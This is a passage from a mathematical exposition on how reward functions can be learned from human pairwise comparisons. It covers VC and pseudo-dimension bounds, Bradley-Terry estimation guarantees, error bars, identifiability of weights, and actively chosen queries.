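The comparison class of $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of all $h_r$ with $r$ in $\mathcal{R}$. Each input is a prompt with two responses, and the VC dimension of the class is the largest number of inputs that rewards in $\mathcal{R}$ can label in every possible way. The fundamental theorem applies to this class unchanged. In *Learning Time Dependent Choice*, Chase and Prasad (2018) restate it for preferences: one can learn a model of preferences from examples of choices if and only if the model's VC dimension is finite.

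For a linear reward $r(x,y) = \theta\cdot\varphi(x,y)$ with $d$ features, the first response wins when

$$\theta \cdot z > 0, \qquad z = \varphi(x,y_1) - \varphi(x,y_2).$$

Each comparison depends only on the vector $z$ of feature differences, and the vectors a rule labels "yes" form a half-space bounded by a plane through the origin. If the feature differences span all $d$ dimensions, the VC dimension of the comparison class is exactly $d$.

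The VC dimension is at least $d$ because we can pick $d$ pairs whose difference vectors $z_i$ are linearly independent, and the equations $\theta\cdot z_i = \pm 1$ then have a solution for every choice of signs. It is at most $d$ because any $d+1$ vectors in $d$ dimensions are linearly dependent, so $\sum_i a_i z_i = 0$ for some numbers $a_i$, at least one of them positive. No $\theta$ can give yes on every pair with $a_i > 0$ and no on all the others, because that would make $\sum_i a_i(\theta\cdot z_i)$ strictly positive, but the sum is zero.

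Suppose the two features are accuracy and brevity. One pair of responses differs only in accuracy and another only in brevity, and different weights can produce all four combinations of preferences on these pairs. In a third pair, the first response is ahead in accuracy by as much as in the first pair and in brevity by as much as in the second. A person who favours the first response in both earlier pairs must also favour it here. In this way, linearity lets us infer preferences between responses that haven't been compared from those that have. With ten features, about 260 comparisons are enough in the noise-free case, whether there are a thousand possible responses or $10^{30}$.

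A feature that depends only on the prompt cancels out of $z$, so it adds a weight without increasing the dimension of the comparisons.

### All rankings of N responses

At the other extreme, the class contains every strict ranking of $N$ responses to a single prompt. Ailon (2018), in *An Active Learning Algorithm for Ranking from Pairwise Preferences*, treats rankings as yes/no functions on pairs and gives their VC dimension as $N-1$. If we draw each response as a dot and each comparison as a line between two dots, the $N-1$ lines that join response 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and so on form no closed loop. Whatever the outcomes of these comparisons, they cannot contradict one another, so some ranking agrees with all of them. But any $N$ lines between $N$ dots contain a loop, and no ranking agrees with outcomes that run around it, such as A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

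The number of rankings gives a much weaker bound. For 1,000 responses, $\log_2(1000!)$ is about 8,530, while the VC dimension is 999. With the VC dimension, the formula for a perfect fit gives about 20,000 comparisons, out of 499,500 possible pairs, for an error of 5%. The earlier minimum error of 45% does not apply, because it assumed that 900 of the responses never appear in the data. Here the training and test pairs come from the same distribution. If that distribution is uniform, each response appears in about 40 of the 20,000 comparisons.

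So an unrestricted reward is learnable when there are few enough responses. But the VC dimension grows with the number of responses and adds up across prompts. With $P$ prompts and $N$ responses to each, the class of all rankings within prompts has VC dimension $P(N-1)$, which becomes infinite when the number of prompts is unlimited.

Even where the guarantee holds, it bounds only the average error over pairs, and Ailon points out that this can be a weak guarantee for the ranking itself. An error of 5% on 1,000 responses puts about 25,000 pairs in the wrong order. By an inequality of Diaconis and Graham, the average response is then between 25 and 50 places from its true position. To put responses within a fixed number of places of their true positions, the VC bound for noisy comparisons would require about as many comparisons as there are pairs. The bound also doesn't cover computing time.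 When people's choices contain loops, finding the ranking that contradicts the fewest of them is NP-hard, so probably no algorithm does it quickly for every large set.

### When rewards and their comparisons have different dimensions

The pseudo-dimension is the counterpart of the VC dimension for classes of real-valued functions, such as rewards. A class pseudo-shatters a set of inputs if we can fix a threshold for each input such that, for every pattern of yes and no, some function in the class lies above the threshold at exactly the inputs marked yes. The pseudo-dimension is the size of the largest set the class pseudo-shatters. It governs learning from ratings, where people give each response a number. For linear rewards in $d$ features the pseudo-dimension is $d$, which equals the VC dimension of the comparisons when the feature differences span all directions. In general, either dimension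 can be infinite while the other is very small.

If a fixed score $s$ takes infinitely many values, the class of all its strictly increasing transformations has infinite pseudo-dimension, but the corresponding comparison class has VC dimension 0. All these rewards rank responses in the same way, so the comparison class has a single member, which cannot label even one pair both ways. To show that the pseudo-dimension is infinite, we take $n$ responses in strictly increasing order of score, for any $n$, and give the $i$-th response the threshold $i$. For any pattern of yes and no labels, we set the reward of response $i$ to $i + \tfrac14$ if its label is yes and $i - \tfrac14$ if it is no. Successive rewards differ by at least $\tfrac12$, so they still increase with the score, and some member of the class takes these values.

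For the converse, list all finite patterns of yes and no and number them $k = 1, 2, 3, \dots$ Take infinitely many pairs of responses $(a_i, b_i)$, and for each pattern define one reward:

$$r_k(b_i) = 10k, \qquad r_k(a_i) = \begin{cases} 10k + 1 & \text{if pattern } k \text{ has a yes in place } i,\\ 10k - 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For every $n$ and every way of deciding the first $n$ pairs, one of these rewards decides them that way, so the comparison class has infinite VC dimension. But the pseudo-dimension is 1, because $r_{k+1}$ gives every response a reward at least 8 higher than $r_k$ does. For any response and threshold, the answer to "is the reward above the threshold?" therefore changes at most once as $k$ grows, from no to yes. For two responses with thresholds, the answers change at most twice in total, so they produce at most three of the four possible labellings.

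The large constant $10k$ explains the gap. One exact rating of one response determines $k$, and with it the answer to every comparison, whereas a comparison cancels the constant and reveals only a single entry of the pattern. This class is artificial, but it shows that a bound on the pseudo-dimension of a reward class does not by itself allow any conclusion about learning from comparisons. That requires examining the class of differences $r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$, whose pseudo-dimension does bound the VC dimension of the comparisons, since the answer to a comparison depends only on whether the difference exceeds 0.

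The example with increasing transformations is closer to everyday practice. Economists distinguish a preference, which is a complete set of choices, from a utility function, which attaches numbers to the options. In *Recovering Utility*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023) stress that recovering a utility is harder than recovering a preference, because many utilities describe the same choices. They show that even in a family with only one utility per preference, a sequence of utilities can agree with more and more of the choices and still not approach the true utility. In their positive results, the options are sums of money that depend on how events turn out, and people always prefer more money in every event. Under those conditions, data that recover the preference also recover the utility for many standard models of choice under uncertainty.

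### Dimensions of models of human choice

Decision theorists have calculated VC dimensions for several models of how people choose. Chase and Prasad study choices between plans that pay out over $T$ periods. In the general discounted utility model, a person values a plan $x$ at

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} D(t)\,x_t,$$

where the discount factors $D(t)$ lie between 0 and 1 and fall over time. This is a linear reward with the payoffs as features and the discount factors as weights. Chase and Prasad place its VC dimension between $T-1$ and $T+1$. For the lower bound they use $T-1$ pairs in which the person chooses between slightly less than one unit in period $i$ and one unit in period $i+1$. Each of these choices depends on how steeply $D$ falls from one period to the next, and a person can be patient about one delay and impatient about another in any combination.

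The half-space argument lowers the upper bound to $T$, and the fact that all weights are positive lowers it to $T-1$. If the difference vectors of $T$ pairs are linearly independent, some combination $\sum_i c_i z_i$ equals the vector $(1,\dots,1)$, whose product with any positive weights is positive. The person therefore cannot answer no wherever $c_i > 0$ and yes everywhere else. (If the vectors are dependent, the earlier argument already rules out shattering.)

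Economists more often assume exponential discounting, $D(t) = \delta^t$, with a single discount factor $\delta$ for the whole plan. The reward is then a polynomial in the unknown $\delta$, and this one parameter can still produce fairly varied behaviour. Suppose someone can either do nothing or take a plan that costs 54 now, pays 150 next year and costs 100 the year after. The plan's discounted value is $-54 + 150\delta - 100\delta^2$, which is positive only for $\delta$ between 0.6 and 0.9. Very impatient and very patient people therefore decline the plan, and people in between accept it.

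Each comparison of two plans gives a polynomial of degree at most $T-1$, whose sign can change at most $T-1$ times as $\delta$ varies. Across $n$ comparisons there are at most $n(T-1)$ changes, hence at most $n(T-1)+1$ labellings. Shattering needs $2^n$ of them, so

$$2^n \le n(T-1) + 1.$$

For $T = 100$ this rules out $n = 10$, so the VC dimension is at most 9, compared with 99 for general discounting. Chase and Prasad prove a lower bound of $\log_2(T-1)$, so it is at least 6. They find the same logarithmic growth for hyperbolic discounting, $D(t) = 1/(1+\alpha t)$, which models people as more impatient about short delays than distant ones, and for quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which adds a second parameter. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and a failure probability of $\delta = 0.05$, the formula for a perfect fit gives about 2,000 choices for general discounting over 100 periods and at most about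 240 for exponential discounting. In these simpler models, an analyst can also find, in polynomial time, parameters that fit the observed choices.

Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, apply the same method to policymakers, who choose between policies that affect $d$ people. Their model assumes that the analyst knows how much each policy benefits each person, and that the policymaker ranks policies by a weighted power mean of these benefits:

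$$M_p(u) = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i u_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}.$$

With $p = 1$, the power mean is a weighted average, the utilitarian standard. As $p$ falls, people who are badly off count for more, and in the limit $p \to -\infty$ only the worst-off person matters. For two people with equal weights, a policy with benefits $(3,0)$ has a higher power mean than one with benefits $(1,1)$ when $p$ is above about 0.63, and a lower one when $p$ is below that.

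If the weights are known and only $p$ is unknown, this class is a natural example in which the two dimensions differ. The power mean of a fixed policy never falls as $p$ rises, so it crosses a given threshold at most once, and the pseudo-dimension is 1. In a comparison, both policies' values rise with $p$, and which policy has the higher value can change several times. Pardeshi and colleagues plot one pair for which it changes five times. In general it can change up to $2d-1$ times, and counting labellings as before shows that the VC dimension of the comparisons is below $2(\log_2 d + 1)$. They also prove a lower bound that grows like $\log_2 d$, and say that the dependence on $d$ surprised them. For $d = 1{,}024$ people, their formula gives a VC dimension of at most 21, and the inequality behind it, $2^m \le (2d-1)m + 1$, gives at most 14. If the weights are unknown too, the bound is $8(d\log_2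 d + 1)$, which is nearly proportional to the number of people.

Noise increases the number of comparisons needed but does not change the VC dimension. If every comparison has the same probability $\rho$ of being wrong, the number their bound requires grows by a factor of $1/(1-2\rho)^2$, which is about 4.7 at $\rho = 0.27$. In simulations with logistic noise, the kind that Bradley-Terry assumes, an average of only 71.4% of the training comparisons were correct. With known weights, the learned functions still ordered an average of more than 93% of noise-free test pairs correctly. The simulated policymakers followed a power mean, so the result supports the claim about noise but does not show whether real policymakers fit the model.

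Exponential discounting and power means are not linear in their unknown parameters, yet people's choices under them can be easier to learn than choices under a linear reward with the same number of inputs. Linearity is thus one of several ways to obtain a finite VC dimension. Balcan, Vitercik and White (2016), in *Learning Combinatorial Functions from Pairwise Comparisons*, study how consumers value bundles of $n$ goods. When a further good adds less value the more goods the consumer already has (submodularity), their algorithm needs roughly $n/\varepsilon^3$ examples. But its guarantee covers only pairs of bundles whose values differ by a factor of at least about $\sqrt{n}$, which is 10 for a hundred goods. No efficient algorithm can reduce this factor much below $n^{1/3}$. If at most $k$ goods interact at a time, the guarantee extends to all pairs, with about $n^k/\varepsilon^2$ examples.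 The value is then linear again, with one feature for each group of up to $k$ goods.

Plausible models of choice can fail this condition. Under max-min expected utility, a cautious person considers several possible sets of probabilities and judges each gamble by whichever set gives the lowest expected utility. The sets the person considers are unknown and can take unlimited forms. Basu and Echenique found that this model has infinite VC dimension, as Pardeshi and colleagues report, so no number of observed choices guarantees good predictions for every distribution of gambles. Judging a policy by its worst-off person avoids this problem because that rule has no unknown parameters.

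## Linear rewards: the assumption and its guarantees

If rewards are linear and choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, a stronger guarantee than the VC bound is possible. The learner gets an error bar for each pair's reward difference, as well as an average error rate over pairs. This guarantee depends on several conditions, of which linearity is the least restrictive.

### What the assumption includes

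Zhu and colleagues assume that the reward is linear, $r_\theta(x,y) = \theta\cdot\varphi(x,y)$, and that the learner knows the fixed feature function $\varphi$. They also assume that no feature vector is longer than $L$, that no weight vector is longer than $B$, and that the true reward equals $r_{\theta^\star}$ for some $\theta^\star$ of length at most $B$. Their guarantee is useful only if the number of features $d$ is also small compared with the number of comparisons.

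Suppose the features are accuracy and brevity, with weights 2 and 1. A response with features $(0.9, 0.4)$ then has reward 2.2, and one with features $(0.5, 1.0)$ has reward 2.0. Bradley-Terry predicts that people choose the more accurate response 55% of the time. The reward is linear in the weights, but the features can be any function of the text, such as the square of the response's length, or whether the prompt asks for code and the response contains some. A linear reward therefore does not imply that doubling some quality of a response doubles its reward.

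Linearity by itself does not restrict the reward function. Take $N$ responses to one prompt and give the $i$-th response a one-hot feature vector, with a 1 in place $i$ and 0 everywhere else. Then $\theta\cdot\varphi(y_i) = \theta_i$, so we can write any reward function on the $N$ responses as a linear one with $d = N$ by setting each weight to the reward of its response. In the example with 1,000 responses, of which 100 appear in the comparisons, the data contain no information about 900 of these weights, as the no-free-lunch argument implies.

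If a single feature equals the true reward, the reward is linear with $d = 1$, but a learner that knew this feature would already know the reward. Linearity is a restrictive assumption because someone must choose a fairly short list of features without knowing the reward, and the list must include everything that people's judgements depend on.

The number of features depends on where they come from. For language models, theorists usually use the vector that the model computes just before its output. In the models that Liu and colleagues list, the size of this vector ranges from 768 for the smallest GPT-2 to 12,288 for GPT-3, and it is 4,096 for many models with about 7 billion parameters. These numbers are large for a regression but tiny compared with $10^{30}$ possible responses. Zhu and colleagues say they hold the features fixed to keep the analysis simple, and acknowledge that InstructGPT's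 developers could train the features along with the weights.

Zhu and colleagues also require the weights to sum to zero. With one-hot features, this removes the constant that cannot be learned from comparisons. But if the features were accuracy and brevity, they could not both have positive weights. Adding a dummy feature that is 0 for every response solves this, because its weight can bring the sum to zero without changing any reward. The only drawback is a somewhat larger $B$.

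### From comparisons to weights

For the $i$-th of $n$ comparisons, let $z_i$ be the features of the first response minus those of the second. Under Bradley-Terry, people prefer the first with probability $\sigma(\theta^\star\cdot z_i)$. The maximum-likelihood fit, which minimises the average loss over the recorded choices, is therefore a logistic regression on feature differences.

The result cannot be equally accurate in every direction, because the comparisons may have varied some features a lot and others hardly at all. Zhu and colleagues account for this with the matrix

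$$\Sigma = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n z_i z_i^{\top}.$$

If $\Delta = \hat\theta - \theta^\star$ is the error in the fitted weights, its length in the norm of $\Sigma$ satisfies

$$\|\Delta\|_\Sigma^2 = \Delta^\top\Sigma\,\Delta = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(\Delta\cdot z_i)^2.$$

This is the mean squared error of the estimated reward differences over the compared pairs. A wrong weight on a feature that never varied does not affect this error.

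Their central lemma states that, for any $\lambda > 0$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^\star\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}+\lambda B^2}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{2+e^{-LB}+e^{LB}},$$

where $C$ is a constant that they do not specify and $I$ is the identity matrix. The proof compares how steep the loss is at the true weights with how sharply it curves around them.

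The curvature determines $\gamma$. As a function of the reward difference $t = \theta\cdot z$, the loss on one comparison has second derivative

$$\sigma(t)\big(1-\sigma(t)\big) = \frac{1}{2+e^{-t}+e^{t}},$$

which is 0.25 at $t=0$ and falls towards zero as $t$ grows in either direction. If $|t|$ never exceeds $LB$, the second derivative is at least $\gamma$ everywhere, and moving the weights by $\Delta$ adds an upward bend of at least about $\gamma\|\Delta\|_\Sigma^2$ to the loss. (Zhu and colleagues' own proof has $2LB$ in place of $LB$. That is the safe value if $L$ bounds the feature vectors, because the difference of two vectors of length $L$ can have length $2L$. The formula with $LB$ is correct if $L$ bounds the differences.)

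The gradient of the loss at the true weights is an average of $n$ terms, each equal to the predicted probability minus the actual outcome (1 or 0), multiplied by $z_i$. Because the true weights predict the probabilities exactly, every term has mean zero and the terms mostly cancel. In a norm matched to $\Sigma$, the squared size of the average is at most of the order of $(d+\log(1/\delta))/n$. The $d$ appears because random error can move the estimate in $d$ independent directions. This step uses both Bradley-Terry and realisability, because if no weights predicted the probabilities exactly, the terms would not all have mean zero.

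Since $\hat\theta$ minimises the loss, its loss is no higher than that of $\theta^\star$. The decrease from the slope must therefore be at least as large as the increase from the curvature, so $\gamma\|\Delta\|_\Sigma^2$ is at most the size of the slope times $\|\Delta\|_\Sigma$. Dividing by $\gamma\|\Delta\|_\Sigma$ gives the lemma without $\lambda$. The regulariser $\lambda$ makes the norm count errors in every direction, including those that no comparison varied. In those directions the proof uses only the fact that neither weight vector is longer than $B$, which gives the term $\lambda B^2$. If the comparisons vary every direction, $\lambda$ can be zero.

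If we set $LB = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$, $C = 1$ and $\lambda = 0$, the bound falls to 0.1 after about 34,000 comparisons for ten features and about 10.6 million for 4,096 features. These figures show the scale and are not predictions, since $C$ is unknown.

### The cost of near-certain answers

The factor $\gamma$ can affect the required number of comparisons more than $d$ does. That number grows with $1/\gamma^2$, and $\gamma$ is 0.197 at $LB = 1$, 0.045 at $LB = 3$ and 0.0066 at $LB = 5$. Going from $LB = 1$ to $LB = 5$ therefore multiplies the number of comparisons by about 875.

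A comparison on which nearly everyone agrees gives little information about the size of the reward difference. If one response wins 99.9% of the time, a few hundred comparisons will probably all come out the same way, as they would if it won 99.99% of the time. Liu and colleagues express this with the Fisher information, which measures how much an observation helps pin down a parameter. A comparison with win probability $p$ and feature difference $z$ contributes $p(1-p)\,zz^\top$. For the same $z$, it takes about 25 comparisons at $p = 0.99$ to provide as much information as one at $p = 0.5$.

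The lemma overstates this effect because it assumes every comparison has the largest reward difference that the bounds allow. It also bounds the noise in each answer by its largest possible size, although near-certain answers have very little noise. In Liu and colleagues' large-sample formula, the variance of the estimate is the inverse of the accumulated information. Under this formula, if every pair had $p(1-p)$ equal to $\gamma$, the required number of comparisons would grow like $1/\gamma$ instead of $1/\gamma^2$, which at $LB = 5$ is 150 times fewer.

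Proofs for other reward classes use a similar conversion. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) considers a finite class of $N$ rewards between 0 and 1. It first bounds the sum of squared errors in the predicted choice probabilities by $\log(N/\delta)$, then divides by the slope of the logistic function to get errors in reward differences. For rewards in this range, the slope is at least $1/(2e)$, or about 0.18, so squared errors in reward differences can be up to $4e^2$, or about 30, times as large as squared errors in probability. (The paper has $2e$ instead because it does not square the slope.) The logarithm of the class size takes the place of $d$ in the bound for linear rewards.

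Theorists can avoid the exponential factor for some aims. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also assumes a linear reward that lies in the class. It notes that earlier bounds for learners that gather comparisons as they go contain the factor $\exp(R_{\max})$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. It describes later work that removes this factor by measuring the learner's shortfall in preferences instead of rewards.

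Upper bounds can also mislead about which method is better. When judges rank $K$ responses at a time, fitting the full ranking formula is more accurate in large samples than splitting the rankings into pairs. Yet Zhu and colleagues' bound for the full formula has an extra factor of $K^4$ in the number of rankings needed (256 for $K = 4$), which their bound for pairs does not. They think this factor probably comes from a loose analysis.

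### An error bar for any pair

The lemma bounds an average over the compared pairs, but it also gives a bound for any other pair. Let $v$ be the feature difference of a new pair. The error in its estimated reward difference is $\Delta\cdot v$. With $M = \Sigma+\lambda I$, we can write

$$|\Delta\cdot v| = \big|(M^{1/2}\Delta)\cdot(M^{-1/2}v)\big| \le \|\Delta\|_M\,\sqrt{v^\top M^{-1}v},$$

where the last step is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The lemma bounds $\|\Delta\|_M$, and the learner can compute the square root from the features alone, without knowing how anyone judged the new pair. Their product is the error bar.

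Suppose that in every comparison the two responses are equally brief and differ by 1 in accuracy. Then $\Sigma = \mathrm{diag}(1,0)$, and with $\lambda = 0.01$ the matrix $M$ is $\mathrm{diag}(1.01,\,0.01)$. For a new pair that differs only in accuracy, $v = (1,0)$ and the square root is $\sqrt{1/1.01}$, or about 1. For a pair that differs only in brevity, $v = (0,1)$ and the square root is $\sqrt{1/0.01} = 10$, so the error bar is about ten times as long.

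More comparisons of the same kind will not shorten the error bar for brevity. Zhu and colleagues suggest setting $\lambda$ to $(d+\log(1/\delta))/(B^2\gamma^2n)$, which shrinks as the number of comparisons $n$ grows. With this choice, the error bar for accuracy shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, while the one for brevity stays at a fixed multiple of $B$. The only information about the weight of brevity is still the initial assumption that the weight vector has length at most $B$.

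This changes if a few comparisons vary brevity. If 100 of 10,000 comparisons differ by 1 in brevity alone and the rest differ by 1 in accuracy alone, then $\Sigma = \mathrm{diag}(0.99,\,0.01)$ and $\lambda$ can be zero. The bar for brevity is still about ten times as long as the bar for accuracy, but now it shrinks as the data grow. It is about as long as it would be if the learner had only the 100 comparisons that vary brevity.

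With one-hot features, the error bar depends on how the comparisons connect the responses. If no chain of comparisons links two responses, only the bound $B$ limits the error in their reward difference. If 101 responses form a single chain, with equally many comparisons between each response and the next, the error bar for the two ends is ten times as long as the bar for two neighbours. This is because the learner has to add up 100 estimated differences, and the bar grows with the square root of that number. A short list of shared features removes the need for such chains, because each comparison also helps to estimate reward differences between responses it did not involve.

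The lemma's inequality holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, and when it does, the error bars for all pairs are valid, whether there are a thousand possible responses or $10^{30}$. A VC bound guarantees only a low average error on comparisons from the same source as the training data. In the example where brevity never varies, the learner can predict such comparisons very well without having learned anything about brevity, and the VC bound doesn't show this gap. The error bars do, which is useful if a new policy starts to write shorter responses. But they account only for uncertainty about the weights, so the true error can exceed them if people also care about something that is not among the features.

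### Predicting the true order when there are near-ties

*Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) examines what can be learned about linear rewards without assuming Bradley-Terry. In its model, each of the $d$ features lies between 0 and 1. The weights sum to 1 and are non-negative, so more of a feature never makes a response worse. People prefer the first response with probability $F(\theta^\star\cdot z)$, where $F$ is the cumulative distribution function of the noise. A logistic $F$ gives Bradley-Terry, and a Gaussian $F$ gives the older Thurstone-Mosteller model. A reward class counts as efficiently learnable if, for any distribution of pairs, the number of comparisons needed is at most polynomial in $d$, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$.

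The first measure of error is the share of pairs that the learned reward misorders, judged by the true reward. Without noise, learning a linear reward is the half-space problem from the previous section, so linear rewards are efficiently learnable. With noise, they are not efficiently learnable if $F$ is continuous at zero, as it is in both standard models.

The proof uses a distribution that produces only one pair of responses, which are nearly tied. Suppose one response is ahead by 0.01 in accuracy and behind by 0.01 in brevity. Under Bradley-Terry, people choose it 50.25% of the time if only accuracy counts, and 49.75% if only brevity counts. Telling these cases apart with 95% confidence takes about 108,000 answers, or about 10.8 million if the gap is 0.001. A learner that guesses wrong has an error of 100%, since there is no other pair. Ge and colleagues conclude that the number of comparisons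 grows exponentially in $1/\varepsilon$, but their argument supports the stronger claim that no finite number of comparisons is enough for every distribution, because the gap can be as small as we like.

This seems to contradict the theorem that classes of finite VC dimension are learnable, but the theorem concerns a different error. It is about predicting the answers people actually give, including the noisy ones. For the pair with a gap of 0.01, the right order predicts 50.25% of answers and the wrong order 49.75%, so choosing the wrong one costs half a percentage point. In general, if $p$ is the probability that a person prefers the first response, a rule $h$ makes more mistakes than the true order by

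$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,|2p-1|\cdot \mathbf{1}\{h \text{ disagrees with the true order}\}\,\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the statement is true and 0 otherwise. Near-ties have $|2p-1|$ close to zero and barely count. The VC bound for noisy data, with its rough figure of 5,200 comparisons for ten features, therefore still holds.

The negative result is correct but matters little, because the learner cannot find the true order only when responses have almost equal rewards, and choosing the worse of two such responses loses almost no reward. Ge and colleagues point out that training on noisy answers while measuring error against the true order amounts to a shift between training and test data.

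The true order becomes learnable when near-ties are rare. Suppose Bradley-Terry holds and the reward differences are spread evenly between $-1$ and $1$. Only 1% of pairs then differ by less than 0.01, so a learner that gets all of them wrong can still have an error of only 1%. A rule that disagrees with the true order on a share $\varepsilon$ of pairs must mispredict people's answers more often than the true order does, by at least about $\varepsilon^2/4$, even if all the disagreements are on the closest pairs. By the VC bound, the number of comparisons needed to exclude such rules grows at most like $d/\varepsilon^4$, which is large but polynomial in $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$.

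Ge and colleagues state a general version. Their theorem requires that the features have a distribution without spikes, gaps near the centre or heavy tails, and that the share of pairs with nearly 50-50 answers shrinks at least as fast as some power of the distance from 50%, which is known as the Tsybakov noise condition. They then apply an existing algorithm that also runs in polynomial time. (Their proof that Bradley-Terry satisfies the noise condition has a gap, because its bound on the share of near-ties exceeds 1 when the ties are very close. The assumption of thin tails is enough to repair it.)

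### Recovering the weights

The other measure of error is the squared distance between the learned and the true weights. Under this measure, learning can remain impossible even without noise. Suppose that in every pair one response is better on both accuracy and brevity. Since neither weight is negative, people who answer without noise always choose the better response, whether they care only about accuracy, only about brevity, or about both. Their answers are the same for every $\theta$, so they contain no information about it. The weight vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are $\sqrt2$ apart, so any guess has a squared error of at least $1/2$ for one of them.

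Prediction is easy with the same data, because the rule "choose the response that is better on both features" predicts every new comparison from this source correctly. A finite VC dimension guarantees that a learner will find a rule that predicts this well, but not that the rule will have the right weights. The weights matter when someone has to choose between an accurate response and a brief one.

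If people's choices are suitably noisy, the weights can be recovered from the same pairs. Suppose the better response scores 0.8 higher on accuracy and 0.2 higher on brevity. With weights $(0.9,\,0.1)$, the reward difference is 0.74, and Bradley-Terry predicts that 67.7% of people choose the better response. With weights $(0.1,\,0.9)$, the difference is 0.26 and the predicted share is 56.5%. An observed share of 67.7% therefore implies a weight of 0.9 on accuracy. With 1,000 answers, this estimate has a standard error of about 0.11.

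Ge and colleagues show that maximum likelihood recovers the weights under other known noise distributions too, if

$$F'(t)^2 - F''(t)\,F(t) \ge \gamma$$

for some $\gamma > 0$. For the logistic function the left side is $F^3(1-F)$, which tends to zero for large differences. The condition therefore cannot hold for every $t$, as the theorem requires, but it does hold over the range from $-1$ to $1$ that their reward differences can take. The resulting bound is again in the norm of $\Sigma$. Turning it into an ordinary distance between weight vectors requires dividing by the square root of the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$, which measures how much the comparisons vary in the direction they vary least. If some combination of features never varies, noise does not help to find its weight.

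### Why noise can carry information

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, find the same effect without assuming linear rewards. They study agents that act over many steps and ask which reward functions would produce identical data if the data were unlimited. The order of the options, which is all that noise-free comparisons reveal, at best fixes the reward up to multiplication by a positive constant, and in some environments it leaves much more freedom. Comparisons with Bradley-Terry noise reveal the reward exactly for everything that can happen in the environment. (Even the additive constant is recoverable, because their model allows comparisons between doing something and an empty sequence whose reward is zero.)

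*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* gives an example in which the order of outcomes is not enough to decide whether to take a gamble. The gamble yields a reward of $r_{\text{win}}$ or $-10$ with equal probability, and the alternative is a safe outcome with reward 0. Noise-free comparisons of outcomes show only that winning is better than safety and safety is better than losing, which is true for every positive $r_{\text{win}}$. But the gamble is worth taking only if $r_{\text{win}}$ is more than 10.

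Under Bradley-Terry, the share of people who choose safety over a certain win would settle this. That share is about 1 in 8,100 if $r_{\text{win}}$ is 9 and about 1 in 60,000 if it is 11, so distinguishing the two takes tens of thousands of comparisons. This is the problem of small $\gamma$ again. Comparisons with outcomes in between would help, because people disagree more often when the difference in reward is smaller, and the learner could add up several of these differences.

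Noise in people's choices gives information about the size of a reward difference only if the probability of a mistake depends on that size in a known way. If people press the wrong button 10% of the time, the better response wins 90% of comparisons whether it is slightly or vastly better, so the frequencies show only which response is better. Skalse and colleagues stress that their result relies heavily on the exact form of the noise. They also assume that the learner knows every choice probability exactly, which would take infinitely many answers.

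Judges also disagree for reasons other than a small reward difference. Liu and colleagues describe models in which each judge has a reliability $\beta$ and chooses the first response with probability $\sigma(\beta(r_1-r_2))$. A difference of 1 with $\beta = 1$ and a difference of 2 with $\beta = 0.5$ both give 73%. The same share can arise without any mistakes if 73 people in 100 firmly prefer one response and the remaining 27 prefer the other just as firmly. Fitting a single Bradley-Terry model to all 100 people's choices would then give a modest reward difference, even though every person has a strong preference.

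*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves a general version of this objection. In its model, the log-odds of choosing option $i$ over option $j$ are

$$\ell_{ij} = \beta_{ij}(v_i - v_j) + \eta_{ij},$$

where $v$ is the reward, $\beta_{ij}$ is how much attention people pay to the comparison, and $\eta_{ij}$ is a default that applies regardless of reward, such as a habit of choosing the longer answer. For any rewards and any attention levels whatever, setting $\eta_{ij} = \ell_{ij}-\beta_{ij}(v_i-v_j)$ reproduces the observed probabilities exactly. Without restrictions on attention and defaults, even the order of the rewards is therefore undetermined. If the defaults are all zero, the order is determined but the sizes are not, because more attention to a pair can always make up for a smaller difference. The paper concludes that more comparisons, a larger reward model or a Bayesian prior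 cannot solve this problem on their own.

This weakens the claim that reward models learn how much better one response is than another. The evidence for that claim is a set of proofs that assume Bradley-Terry, and we cannot tell from the frequencies alone whether Bradley-Terry describes why people disagree. Predicting new comparisons from the same source depends much less on that assumption. If attention and defaults stay the same, a model can predict people's choices correctly even if it attributes them to the wrong causes.

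### Choosing the comparisons

The noise-free failure above occurred because every pair was uninformative. Ge and colleagues show that a learner that can choose its own pairs avoids it. With two features and weights that sum to 1, only the weight of accuracy, $\theta_1$, is unknown. The learner asks about a pair in which the first response is ahead by $1-t$ in accuracy and behind by $t$ in brevity. The reward difference is

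$$\theta_1(1-t) - (1-\theta_1)\,t = \theta_1 - t,$$

so the answer shows whether $\theta_1$ is above or below $t$. The learner starts with $t = 0.5$ and halves the remaining interval each time. After ten answers it knows $\theta_1$ to within about 0.0005.

With $d$ features, their algorithm does the same along $d-1$ directions in weight space. It needs on the order of $d\log(\sqrt d/\varepsilon)$ comparisons to estimate the weights to within a distance $\varepsilon$ of their true values. For ten features and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this is about 72. Each additional decimal place takes three or four more answers per direction, whereas a learner that estimates a frequency needs a hundred times as many answers. So the structured noise that made recovery possible for a passive learner does not help a learner that can ask well-chosen questions and get reliable answers.

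When answers are noisy, their algorithm repeats each question and takes the majority. If there is no clear majority after enough repetitions, the two responses must have nearly equal rewards, which is itself an accurate measurement of the weights in that direction. The theorem gives the number of answers as the order of

$$\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{(p_0-\tfrac12)^2}, \qquad p_0 = F\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{d-1}}\right),$$

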